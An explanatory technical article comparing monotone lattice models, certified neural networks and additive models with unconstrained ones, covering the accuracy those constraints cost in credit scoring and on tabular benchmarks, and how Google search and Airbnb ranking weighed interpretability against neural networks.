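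f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + x₁x₂θ₁₁.

At (0.5, 0.25), the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. The output is 0.0375 + 0.05 + 0.1125 + 0.1125 = 0.3125.

The lattice is monotone in both inputs if four inequalities hold:

- θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₀ (0.3 ≥ 0.1) and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₀₁ (0.9 ≥ 0.4) for the first input
- θ₀₁ ≥ θ₀₀ (0.4 ≥ 0.1) and θ₁₁ ≥ θ₁₀ (0.9 ≥ 0.3) for the second input

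These inequalities are sufficient because the slope with respect to the first input, (1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), is always a weighted average of its values at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. In the example, those values are 0.2 and 0.5. If neither value is negative, the slope cannot be negative anywhere. The inequalities are also necessary, since the corners are themselves possible inputs. Unlike a rule that forbids negative weights, they exclude no monotone function that the lattice could represent.

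The inputs interact, because the first has two and a half times as much effect when the second is high. With corner values of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, the lattice would still be monotone, but each input would have less effect when the other is high.

Inequalities on the corners can enforce other rules too. TensorFlow's guide to its lattice library describes a "pairwise trust" constraint, which could require a café's star rating to matter more when the café has more reviews. For two inputs, θ₁₁ − θ₀₁ must then be at least θ₁₀ − θ₀₀.

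Lattices are difficult to scale because the number of corners and monotonicity constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A lattice with D inputs and two grid values for each has 2^D corners. Making it monotone in every input requires D·2^(D−1) inequalities, one for each edge of the D-dimensional cube.

| Inputs | Corner values | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
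| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |
| 49 | about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

### Calibrated lattices at Google

Over the next few years, a group at Google worked on reducing this growth. Their first main paper on monotone lattices was *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015; published in a journal in 2016). It lists earlier methods that guaranteed monotonicity. None had been tested on more than 11 inputs, and only one, tested on two inputs, had used more than 3,434 examples.

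They first improved the lattice by giving each input a calibrator, a curve made of straight segments that rescales the input before it enters the lattice. Training fits the calibrators and the lattice together. If the calibrators bend in the right places, the lattice needs only two grid values per input. On the task of scoring how well an ad matched a search, a lattice with calibrators reached 78.7% accuracy with 57 parameters. The best lattice without calibrators reached 78.4% with four grid values per input and 1,024 parameters.

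The second improvement was faster interpolation. The formula above uses all 2^D corners, but simplex interpolation sorts the inputs by size and uses only D + 1. At (0.5, 0.25), it puts weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on θ₀₀, θ₁₀ and θ₁₁, which gives 0.35 instead of 0.3125. The same inequalities guarantee monotonicity. For 20 inputs, simplex interpolation took 750 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the full formula, and accuracy hardly changed.

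Gupta and colleagues tested lattices on five tasks at Google, with training sets of 8,000 to 400 million examples. On three of the tasks, they compared a monotone lattice with a random forest, which has no monotonicity guarantee.

| Task | Training examples | Inputs | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same business? | 8,000 | 9 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
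| Does an ad match a search? | 235,996 | 5 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Should a page show a certain element? | 20,000 | 16 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The business listings show why interactions matter. Two pizza places can share an address because one closed and another opened there, so a matching address should count for little when the names differ. Two Starbucks cafés across the street from each other have the same name but are different businesses. A linear model handles both cases badly because it adds a fixed amount for each kind of similarity.

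On these three tasks, the monotone lattice was about as accurate as the random forest, or more accurate. The other two tasks are weaker evidence. One involved combining two existing predictors of user categories and had no monotonicity constraints. The other, ranking YouTube videos, had the largest training set, but the monotone lattice was compared only with an unconstrained lattice. The unconstrained lattice did slightly better on recorded clicks but worse in live tests. None of the five comparisons included a deep neural network.

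Training was slow because each update could break some of the inequalities, and the software then had to move the corner values back into order. Training was generally 10 to 1,000 times faster without the constraints. Memory also limited the models to not much more than 20 inputs in practice, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### Ensembles of small lattices

Later in 2016, Canini, Cotter and colleagues replaced the single large lattice with a sum of small ones, each covering a few inputs (*Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*). If every small lattice is monotone and no weight in the sum is negative, the whole model is monotone. On a task with 54 inputs, the best ensemble had 350 lattices of six inputs each, for a total of 350 × 2⁶ = 22,400 corner values. A single lattice would have needed 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

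Such a model is a compromise between an additive model and a full lattice. Inputs can interact only if they share a small lattice, so the choice of groups matters. The simplest approach groups inputs at random. The Crystals algorithm instead trains a tiny lattice on every pair of inputs and measures the strength of their interaction as the squared difference between the slopes of opposite edges. In the worked example, those slopes are 0.2 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.3² = 0.09. It is zero for a pair that doesn't interact. The algorithm then swaps inputs between lattices so that strongly interacting pairs end up together. On a task with 12 inputs, this did about as well as trying many random groupings, with up to 1,000 times less computation.

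On the task with 54 inputs, nine of them monotone, the ensembles were 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than random forests, which needed about ten times as much running time and memory. A second task, with 29 inputs, had two test sets. On examples drawn like the training data, the ensemble and the random forest were practically equal (75.18% versus 75.23%). On a broader sample from more countries, which was closer to actual use, the ensemble did better than the random forest (91.15% versus 90.51%).

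### Deep lattice networks

Testing every pair became expensive with more than about 50 inputs. You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, let training find the combinations instead. A typical network of theirs has six layers:

1. Calibrators rescale each input.
2. A linear layer mixes the inputs into new quantities. Monotone inputs get only non-negative weights and stay separate from the rest.
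3. More calibrators rescale these quantities.
4. Small lattices each combine several of them.
5. Calibrators rescale the lattices' outputs.
6. A final linear layer combines the results.

If a lattice has at least one monotone input, its output is treated as monotone, and the next layer must be monotone in that output. Each layer preserves the direction of the effect, so the whole stack does too. The layers between the lattices are important because lattices that use the full interpolation formula and feed directly into each other, with no input used twice, are equivalent to one large lattice.

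The main test used 49 inputs, 19 of them monotone, to classify what users of a large internet service wanted. The training data came from the United States and the test data from 20 other countries. Two deep lattice networks reached test accuracies of 72.48% and 72.59%, compared with 72.01% for a Crystals ensemble and 72.02% for a min-max network. A third deep lattice network, with only one lattice, reached 71.73%. The network that scored 72.48% had done best on the validation data, so a developer would have chosen it.

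You and colleagues also predicted quality scores from human raters and whether a result contained useful information.

| Model | Rater score, squared error | Usefulness, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 1.2096 | 65.26% |
| Crystals ensemble | 1.2109 | 65.13% |
| Min-max network | 1.3447 | 63.65% |
| Non-negative ReLU network | 1.3939 | 62.88% |

The non-negative ReLU network came last on both tasks, as one might expect from its convexity. The deep network's gains over Crystals were small. On rater scores, it reduced the error by about 0.1% but had 81,601 parameters, compared with 1,980 for Crystals.

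Every model in the 2017 comparison was monotone in the same inputs. The results show which of these models was most accurate, but not how much the constraint reduced accuracy, because the comparison included no unconstrained network.

### Checking an ordinary network with a solver

A network can be monotone even if some of its weights are negative. For example, f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has slope 3 between 0 and 0.5 and slope 1 between 0.5 and 1, so it rises throughout. A rule that requires non-negative weights would exclude this function because of the −2, and ReLU networks that follow the rule cannot represent its diminishing returns.

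The solver used by Liu and colleagues can certify this function. It gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, so the slope is 3z₁ − 2z₂. The second unit is active only when x is at least 0.5, and the first is then active too. The solver therefore excludes the case where only the second unit is active, which would give a slope of −2. It finds a lowest slope of 1, which proves that the function is monotone.

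Training penalizes downward slopes at 1,024 random points, redrawn at each step, and the developer multiplies the penalty by ten after each failed check. A check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a network with 100 units in its first layer. When there are several inputs, the solver can check one at a time because, as *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* notes, a function is jointly monotone exactly when no two points that differ only in one constrained input violate monotonicity.

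For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into pairs and prove that each pair is monotone. This keeps each check small but rejects some networks that are monotone only as a whole, so training has to push every pair toward monotonicity. The certified networks still made substantial use of negative weights. In the four they examined, 28% to 43% of the paths from monotone inputs to the output had a negative effect.

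They compared their networks with other monotone models on several datasets, including loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The table gives test accuracy.

| Monotone model | Reoffending | Loan default | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| Crystals ensemble | 66.3% | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
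| Non-negative network | 67.3% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| Certified network | 68.8% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

The certified network came first each time, but not by much. The reoffending test set had only 1,235 people, so chance alone could change a model's accuracy by about a percentage point. On the loan data, four of the other five models, including the non-negative network, were within 0.3 points of the certified network.

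The X-ray result depends on how the models handled images. The constraints applied to two ordinary inputs, age and the number of follow-up examinations, while a separate image network turned each X-ray into numbers. Liu and colleagues trained the image network together with the certified model but kept it fixed for XGBoost and the lattice models. When they also kept it fixed for the certified model, that model's accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every other model in the table.

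## How much accuracy do the constraints cost?

The accuracy lost to a constraint is the difference in accuracy between the same kind of model trained with and without it. Most comparisons of lattices and monotone networks do not measure this difference. In an experiment on five credit datasets, boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint had average losses of 0.1% to 2.4% of AUC compared with the same trees without it. For additivity, the best evidence is a public leaderboard on which boosted trees usually beat additive models, though often by a small margin.

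### When a constraint helps and when it hurts

Suppose 10% of borrowers in a lower income band default and 8% in a higher one, and a lender has records of 100 borrowers from each band. In about 27% of such samples, chance alone produces more defaults in the higher band. A flexible model trained on one of these samples would treat higher earners as riskier. A monotone model, constrained never to predict more risk at higher incomes, would instead give both bands the average of their two sample rates. If the true rates follow the constraint, that average always has a smaller total squared error than the two sample rates.

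With 10,000 borrowers in each band, fewer than one sample in a million shows the wrong order. In the rest, the constraint changes nothing, so a true constraint helps less as data accumulate.

Adding data does not remove the error caused by a false constraint. If the true rates were 8% in the lower band and 10% in the higher one, the monotone model would give both bands about 9%, even with ten million records. An unconstrained model would converge to the correct rates. With only 100 records per band, however, the false constraint would still cut the expected squared error by about a sixth, because it would reduce random error by more than the bias it added. A developer who tests a constraint on a small sample can therefore miss that it will make the model less accurate once there is more data.

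Many false constraints still hold over part of an input's range. For example, default risk might fall with age among younger borrowers and rise among the oldest. A rule that risk always falls with age would then be right for most borrowers but wrong for the oldest.

### The price of monotonicity in credit data

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost lose under monotonicity constraints, using five public datasets. Four cover loans or credit cards, and the fifth covers Polish company bankruptcies. For each library and dataset, Koklev trained one model with the constraints and one without. Both used the same training records, inputs and search over settings (625 combinations, or 256 for the largest dataset).

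Koklev constrained an input only if economic reasoning and earlier research indicated a clear direction for its effect on risk and the training data showed the same direction. For example, predicted risk had to rise with debt relative to income and fall with credit score. Koklev left inputs with mixed evidence unconstrained.

The price of monotonicity is the relative loss of AUC:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints

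A 2.4% relative loss in accuracy lowers an AUC of 0.80 to 0.781. Measuring the loss this way makes it look somewhat small, since random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and the same drop removes 6.4% of the model's advantage over guessing.

To see how much of the difference between the models' scores could be luck, Koklev drew 1,000 random samples with replacement from the test records and scored both models on each one. The middle 95% of the resulting differences forms the confidence interval. Because both models are scored on the same borrowers, an unusually easy or hard sample affects their scores similarly, and most of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

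The table shows averages across the three libraries. Its last column gives the relative increase in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise).

| Dataset | Training records | Constrained inputs | Price in AUC | Range across libraries | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.0% |
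| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | −0.5% to 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced accuracy. The Lending Club result is especially relevant to lenders because the models were trained on loans issued between 2007 and 2015 and tested on loans issued in 2017 and 2018. The other four tests split the records at random.

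The changes in AUC were small, but ten of the 15 confidence intervals excluded zero, and all ten indicated a loss. With 225,277 test loans, even a loss of 0.1% can be distinguished from chance.

There is little evidence in these data that constraints improve a model. The only improvement that chance could not easily explain was a 0.2% lower Brier score for CatBoost on Lending Club. One would most expect a benefit on German Credit, which has only 700 training records. CatBoost's AUC rose by 0.5% there, but the interval runs from a loss of 0.8% to a gain of 1.9%. Perhaps the search over settings had already removed most of the overfitting from the unconstrained models.

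The AUC understates how much accuracy the Polish models lost. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, so most of the pairs used to compute the AUC compare a bankrupt company with an obviously healthy one. The constrained models' area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the companies flagged as risky actually fail, fell by 13.6% to 16.4%. The Brier score also rose by 12.9%, which would matter to a bank that used the predicted probabilities to set interest rates.

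Koklev suggests that 41 constraints restricted the models more than such a small dataset could support. This is only a partial explanation, because a true constraint rules out only wrong answers and should help most when data are scarce. It seems more likely that some of the constraints were false for some companies. For instance, a failing company that sells off its machinery can show a rising ratio of sales to assets, so a rule that treats a higher ratio as safer would be wrong for that company. Unnecessarily shallow trees may also reduce accuracy.

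### Constraints that point the wrong way

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that more missed payments could never raise the predicted risk. AUC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for XGBoost with the constraints in the intended directions.

| Dataset | Price with intended directions | Price with reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
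| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

A model with a reversed constraint can do little with that input except ignore it, so the accuracy lost by the reversed models shows roughly how much the predictions depend on the constrained inputs. On Give Me Some Credit, a loss of 21.2% would lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67. The correct constraints reduce accuracy only slightly on that dataset, and this can't be because the constrained inputs are unimportant.

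On the Polish data, reversing the constraints reduced accuracy only 1.6 times as much as imposing them in the intended directions. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction substantially reduce accuracy on this dataset, but also notes that when the intended constraints lose nearly as much accuracy as the reversed ones, that is a reason to reconsider the specification. The second reading fits the data well, because reversing the constraints should have reduced accuracy far more if the intended directions had been right for nearly all companies.

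### What the five datasets leave open

The two datasets that lose the least accuracy are the largest, but they also have the fewest inputs. The one that loses the most is fairly small and has by far the most constraints. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of constraints. A lender with a million records and several hundred inputs could see an accuracy loss like that of either Lending Club or the Polish companies. Constraining first three, then ten, then forty inputs on the same large dataset would help settle this, but Koklev did not vary the number of constraints within a dataset.

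The confidence intervals are also too narrow because they were computed by resampling the test records while keeping the trained models fixed. This leaves out the variation that different training records would cause. Each dataset had only one training-test split.

Koklev, an independent researcher working alone, used public data and asks whether the results carry over to lenders' own datasets. The experiment covers only boosted trees, and monotone neural networks and lattices could lose a different amount of accuracy.

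### The price of additivity

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated leaderboard for models of tabular data. Its maintainers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their quality standards. They run most models with the default settings and with 200 random alternatives. The strongest version of each model usually combines predictions from several of these settings.

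One of the models is the EBM with pair terms, so its results show how much accuracy is lost by excluding interactions among three or more inputs. The loss can be much larger without pair terms, as in Koike's test on bike rentals.

The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset is a match between two models, and the one with the smaller error wins. If model A's rating is g points above model B's, the expected share of wins for A is

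1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−g/400)).

Two models with equal Elo ratings are each expected to win 50% of their comparisons. A model rated 200 points above its opponent is expected to win 76%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to win 91%. The scale is set so that a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings as of June 10, 2026. The last column applies the formula to them.

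| Model, best version | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1,673 | 91% |
| LightGBM | 1,433 | 72% |
| CatBoost | 1,417 | 70% |
| XGBoost | 1,375 | 64% |
| EBM | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

LightGBM should thus be more accurate than the EBM on nearly three-quarters of datasets. A company that cares only about accuracy would normally try LightGBM first, though the EBM would be more accurate on the remaining datasets.

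### What an Elo gap leaves out

Elo ratings don't depend on the size of a win, so a model that beats another by 0.0001 AUC on every dataset gets the same rating as one that wins by 0.1 each time. The leaderboard's developers chose Elo because it gives every dataset equal weight, and they acknowledge that it can reward differences too small to matter in practice.

They therefore publish a second measure, improvability. *Distance from the Best*, a documentation page for the model-comparison software evaluma, defines it as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. In leaderboard files that Lennart Purucker posted in *New LBs*, improvability is 11.6% for LightGBM, 15.3% for the EBM and 31.4% for linear models. By this measure, the EBM closes about four-fifths of the gap between linear models and LightGBM.

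For the 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the figures are 12.3% for LightGBM and 15.4% for the EBM. As a rough illustration, if the best model on a dataset has an AUC of 0.85 and we treat the remaining 0.15 as its error, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.829 and the EBM about 0.823, a difference of 0.006.

The gap between LightGBM and the EBM grows with the amount of data, as one would expect of a constraint that is partly false. On the 36 smaller datasets, improvability is 13.3% for LightGBM and 16.3% for the EBM. On the 15 larger ones, it is 7.4% and 12.9%. The Elo gap grows from 135 to 268 points. With more records, LightGBM can learn complicated interactions that the EBM cannot represent.

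The accuracy lost also depends on how much a team tunes its models. With default settings, the EBM has a rating of 1,207, compared with 1,218 for XGBoost and 1,189 for LightGBM. These differences are well within the margin of error, so a team that never tunes its boosted trees may gain little accuracy from giving up additivity.

A large Elo gap can accompany a modest difference in AUC. The more recent *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) compared 13 models on 19 datasets. LimiX-2, a foundation model, finished 830 Elo points above LightGBM, which corresponds to winning 99% of matches. But on datasets with more than 10,000 rows and a mixture of numbers and categories, LimiX-2's average AUC was 0.892, compared with 0.876 for LightGBM.

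The benchmark has no additive model with curves, but it does include logistic regression, which is additive with straight lines.

| Type of data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | LightGBM | LimiX-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 rows, mixed inputs | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| Over 10,000 rows, mixed inputs | 0.850 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.892 |
| Over 10,000 rows, numbers only | 0.827 | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.996 |

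In the first row, the simplest additive model matches XGBoost and trails LightGBM by less than 0.01. In the last row, which covers a single electricity dataset, it trails XGBoost by 0.143. Some of that deficit may come from fitting straight lines rather than from additivity, so an EBM could do better. Kalelioğlu used default settings throughout and notes that tuning would have improved XGBoost.

### The newest unconstrained models

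Foundation models and systems that automatically train and combine many models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest competitors of additive models on these leaderboards. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that they held all of the top ten places by September. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods as of November, led by Kumo-Tabular at 1,957 and LimiX-2 at 1,948.

These ratings are not comparable with the EBM's 1,272 from June, because a rating depends on the other models in the ranking. TabPFN-3's rating, for example, fell from 1,673 in June to 1,626 in November. But TabPFN-3 was already far ahead of the EBM in June, and in November Kumo-Tabular led TabPFN-3 by 331 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 87%. The gap between the EBM and the most accurate models therefore widened during 2026, at least as measured by wins.

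This applies less clearly to a large lender. *TabArena* leaves out datasets with more than 250,000 training records and tasks that require predicting a later period, as credit models must. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers such cases with 142 datasets. Foundation models were competitive or better on its datasets with up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and conventionally trained neural networks still did best on larger ones. None of its 11 models was an EBM, so it does not measure how much additivity reduces accuracy on large, changing loan portfolios.

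### What a small difference in AUC is worth to a lender

Koklev leaves the link between AUC and profit to future research. The calculation below uses an invented lender to give a sense of scale. It assumes the following:

- The lender receives 100,000 applications a year for loans of $10,000, and 10% of the applicants would default.
- It approves the 80% with the best scores, whichever model it uses, and so lends $800 million.
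- A repaid loan earns $1,000 after funding costs, and a default loses $5,000 after recoveries. Replacing a borrower who repays with one who defaults therefore costs $6,000.
- The scores of good and bad borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width.

Under the last assumption, the centres of the two curves are √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an AUC of 0.80, the distance is 1.19. If the lender sets the cut-off to refuse a fifth of all applicants, it turns down 57.5% of the 10,000 would-be defaulters and lends to the other 4,251. At an AUC of 0.781, it turns down 54.3% and lends to 4,566 of them.

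The table starts from an AUC of 0.80 and applies three of the losses found above. The Polish figure is for companies, so it is only an example of a large loss.

| Source of the loss | New AUC | Extra defaults a year | Yearly cost | Cost per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, Give Me Some Credit (0.2%) | 0.798 | 27 | $160,000 | $2 |
| EBM instead of LightGBM (0.006) | 0.794 | 100 | $600,000 | $7.50 |
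| Monotonicity, Polish bankruptcy (2.4%) | 0.781 | 315 | $1.9 million | $24 |

Before overheads, the lender would earn about $54.5 million a year with the better model. The three losses amount to 0.3%, 1.1% and 3.5% of that.

Although the cost is only $2 on a $10,000 loan, it recurs every year and grows with the business, so a lender ten times as large would lose $1.6 million a year. The estimate is also uncertain. For XGBoost on Give Me Some Credit, the interval for the accuracy lost to the constraints runs from 0.1% to 0.3%, or roughly $80,000 to $240,000 a year.

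A lender that charges riskier borrowers more would also lose money if the model's probabilities were inaccurate, which AUC does not measure. A difference between the models would cost more than the bell curves imply if it were concentrated near the cut-off, and nothing if it were confined to applicants whom both models clearly accept or refuse.

If monotonicity costs this lender $160,000 a year, avoiding one serious dispute with a regulator would cover the cost, or perhaps saving one employee's work on checking and explaining scores. If it costs $1.9 million, the savings would have to be much larger, and the sensible first step would be to look for false constraints and remove them.

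## Why did search, advertising and recommendation move to unconstrained networks?

Online platforms mostly choose ranking models by live experiment. A model can win with a small gain in clicks, bookings or viewing time, but it gets no credit for a guarantee. Advertising and recommendation moved furthest towards unconstrained networks. Airbnb tried a network whose score could only fall as the price rose, lost bookings and abandoned it. Google's web search changed less. In 2025, its engineers still described a system built mostly from readable signals, with neural networks added.

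### Google's hand-built formula

A ranking signal is a number that describes a web page or its fit to a search, such as how many other pages link to it. In 2008, Google combined about 200 signals using a formula its engineers had written by hand. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) reports what Google's Peter Norvig told Anand Rajaraman, who wrote about it on his blog. Google's best machine-learned model matched, and sometimes beat, the manual formula on the company's own quality measures, but Google did not switch. Norvig suggested this was because the engineers believed they could still do better than the model and feared that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on searches unlike its training data.

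Much of this approach survived until at least 2025. The US government had sued Google in 2020 for monopolizing search, and early in 2025 two Google engineers explained the ranking system in calls with the company's expert witness, the computer scientist James Allan. The first set of notes, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), puts the number of raw signals at over 100. Google combines them into top-level signals, such as page quality. Each top-level signal is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals:

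T = w₁·ln(s₁) + w₂·ln(s₂) + …

The engineers also design each signal to have a monotone effect on ranking. A top-level signal of this form is a generalized additive model in which every shape function is a logarithm. If the number of links had a weight of 0.5 (an invented figure), going from 10 links to 20 would add 0.35, and so would going from 1,000 to 2,000.

During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging window. It listed ten results, with each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. An engineer can pick any two results and see which signals put one above the other, much as a lender can compare two applicants on a scorecard.

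HJ Kim, the second engineer, said that his colleagues make a signal by looking at the data, choosing a curve, such as an S-shaped one, and working out where its threshold should be (U.S. Department of Justice, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025). In the extreme case they pick the midpoint by eye, but more often they run a regression on page content, clicks and human raters' judgements. Kim said that almost every signal was hand-crafted in this sense, apart from two neural ones, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". He thought Microsoft's Bing was harder to repair because it relied on complex machine learning.

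Search Engine Roundtable quotes Frédéric Dubut of Bing, who wanted an algorithm that would order pages as human raters do. He argued that doing this at the scale of the web requires a model that generalizes well, and that modern machine learning is very good at generalizing.

Google's formula was not certifiable in the strict sense. The call notes describe a design rule but don't indicate that anyone proved it for the whole system. Later stages also reorder the results, so a page could still move down even if more links always raised its first score. The engineers wanted readable signals mainly so they could find and fix faults, and monotone effects made the signals easier to read.

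### Neural signals in web search

Google began using deep learning in web ranking in 2015 with RankBrain. Amit Singhal, who then ran Google Search, approved it but hesitated to go further because such models were unpredictable and hard to understand, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?*. Singhal left in February 2016, and Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, a leader of its machine-learning work.

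More neural systems followed. The table draws on trial testimony and the notes of the 2025 calls.

| System | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 results | Too expensive to run on hundreds of pages |
| DeepRank | Uses the language model BERT to judge how well a page answers a search | Hard to say what it has learned |
| RankEmbed | Turns the search and each page into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can find pages that lack the searcher's words | Can do poorly on rare searches |
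| MUM | A larger language model that Google uses to train smaller ones | Too slow to run on every search |

Google added these systems to the older signals. One of the most important older signals is Navboost, essentially a giant table of which results people clicked for each search over the previous 13 months. It has no data on a page that nobody has clicked. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that the learned systems fill such gaps by finding a pattern in, say, 300 similar cases and predicting that people will behave the same way in the next one. With deep learning, the systems could find more complex patterns.

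Google found it hard to replace click data with deep models. Slides from the U.S. Department of Justice quote an internal Google message whose writer thought that none of the deep models was as powerful as Navboost, Google's click-based ranking system. In its antitrust ruling against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found that the newest language models had not replaced Navboost either. Google's Pandu Nayak testified that the company balanced these models against other signals and had not "turned over" its ranking to them. Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports that he called it risky to give a deep learning system control of the whole process, since that would make it "very hard to control".

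Engineers also tried to make the neural signals easier to understand. According to notes of the Nayak call, Google could decompose DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals, and combining the two kinds gave better results than before. Kim described a system with the same purpose, eDeepRank, though he did not know its details.

Feeding a network's score into a monotone ranking formula restores only part of what a hand-made signal offers. Suppose a network scores how well a page covers a topic, and the formula always ranks pages higher when that score is higher. An engineer can then see that the topic score lifted a page. But the network computes the score from the page's words, and there is no guarantee about how the score changes when the page's owner adds a sentence.

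Even this arrangement may be temporary. In January 2025, Nayak said Google was rethinking its search system from scratch, with language models in a more prominent role. Engineers were considering how these models could change the retrieval, ranking and display of results, and computing time was one of their concerns.

### How far to trust the court record

The two calls took place while the court was deciding what Google would have to share with competitors, so Google had a reason to describe its signals as the product of long engineering work. In Kim's notes, components are repeatedly described as difficult to build but easy for a rival to copy from Google's data. That description mattered legally because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies, refused to make Google share signals that were "primarily the product of engineering and innovation".

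In trial testimony cited in the 2025 ruling, Nayak said that RankEmbed particularly helped with rare searches, but according to the notes of his call, it can perform poorly on them. These accounts may both be true, since a system can improve on its predecessors and still handle rare searches poorly, but either account alone would mislead a reader.

Still, the main claim is probably right, because Google employees said similar things when they had less to gain. Norvig's account dates from 2008, and Singhal's hesitation was known by 2016. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning*, from about 2021, also describes Google as wary of machine learning that it cannot debug. At the 2023 trial, Google even had some reason to emphasize its neural systems instead. The government argued that Google's huge store of clicks gave it an unfair advantage,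 and some neural systems needed less of that data, such as RankEmbed, which learned from a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models.

More importantly, the notes don't include how much weight each signal carries. The published versions black out several names and details, including the name of the component that combines signals into a final score. A system with a hundred hand-made signals and one dominant neural signal would fit most of what the engineers said. The record therefore shows that Google kept readable signals, but not that those signals decide most rankings.

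The dispute continued in 2026, but the arguments are about data and payments, so they reveal little about how far the redesign around language models has gone. In a January affidavit, Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, opposed sharing spam scores and the data behind RankEmbed, arguing that spammers could use leaked scores to evade detection, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). By July, the government was appealing too, mainly over Google's payments to Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as early as December 9.

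### Airbnb's first neural network

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, published a much clearer record, including its failures. Its search engine must order thousands of available homes so that guests find one they want to book. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes how the ranking model changed. The first version was a hand-written scoring formula. Gradient-boosted trees replaced it and produced one of the largest jumps in bookings in the company's history. When further improvements stalled, the team turned to neural networks.

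The first network to go live had one hidden layer of 32 units and the same inputs as the trees, and it made no difference to bookings. The first real gain came from changing the training objective. The team now trained the network on pairs of listings in which the guest had booked one and passed over the other, rather than training it to predict whether a guest would book each listing. Training also gave more weight to mistakes near the top of the page. Later the team used ten times as much data and a network with two hidden layers, which let them drop a complicated mixture of models they had built in the meantime.

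The move made the system harder to understand. The team had relied on charts that showed how each input affected the boosted trees' score, but for the network these charts only caused confusion. The team also shuffled one input at a time to see how much accuracy fell, and the number of rooms came out as one of the most important inputs. This result was misleading because the number of rooms is closely tied to price and the number of guests, so shuffling it had created impossible homes. Haldar and colleagues still recommended deep learning wholeheartedly, but kept boosted trees for medium-sized problems.

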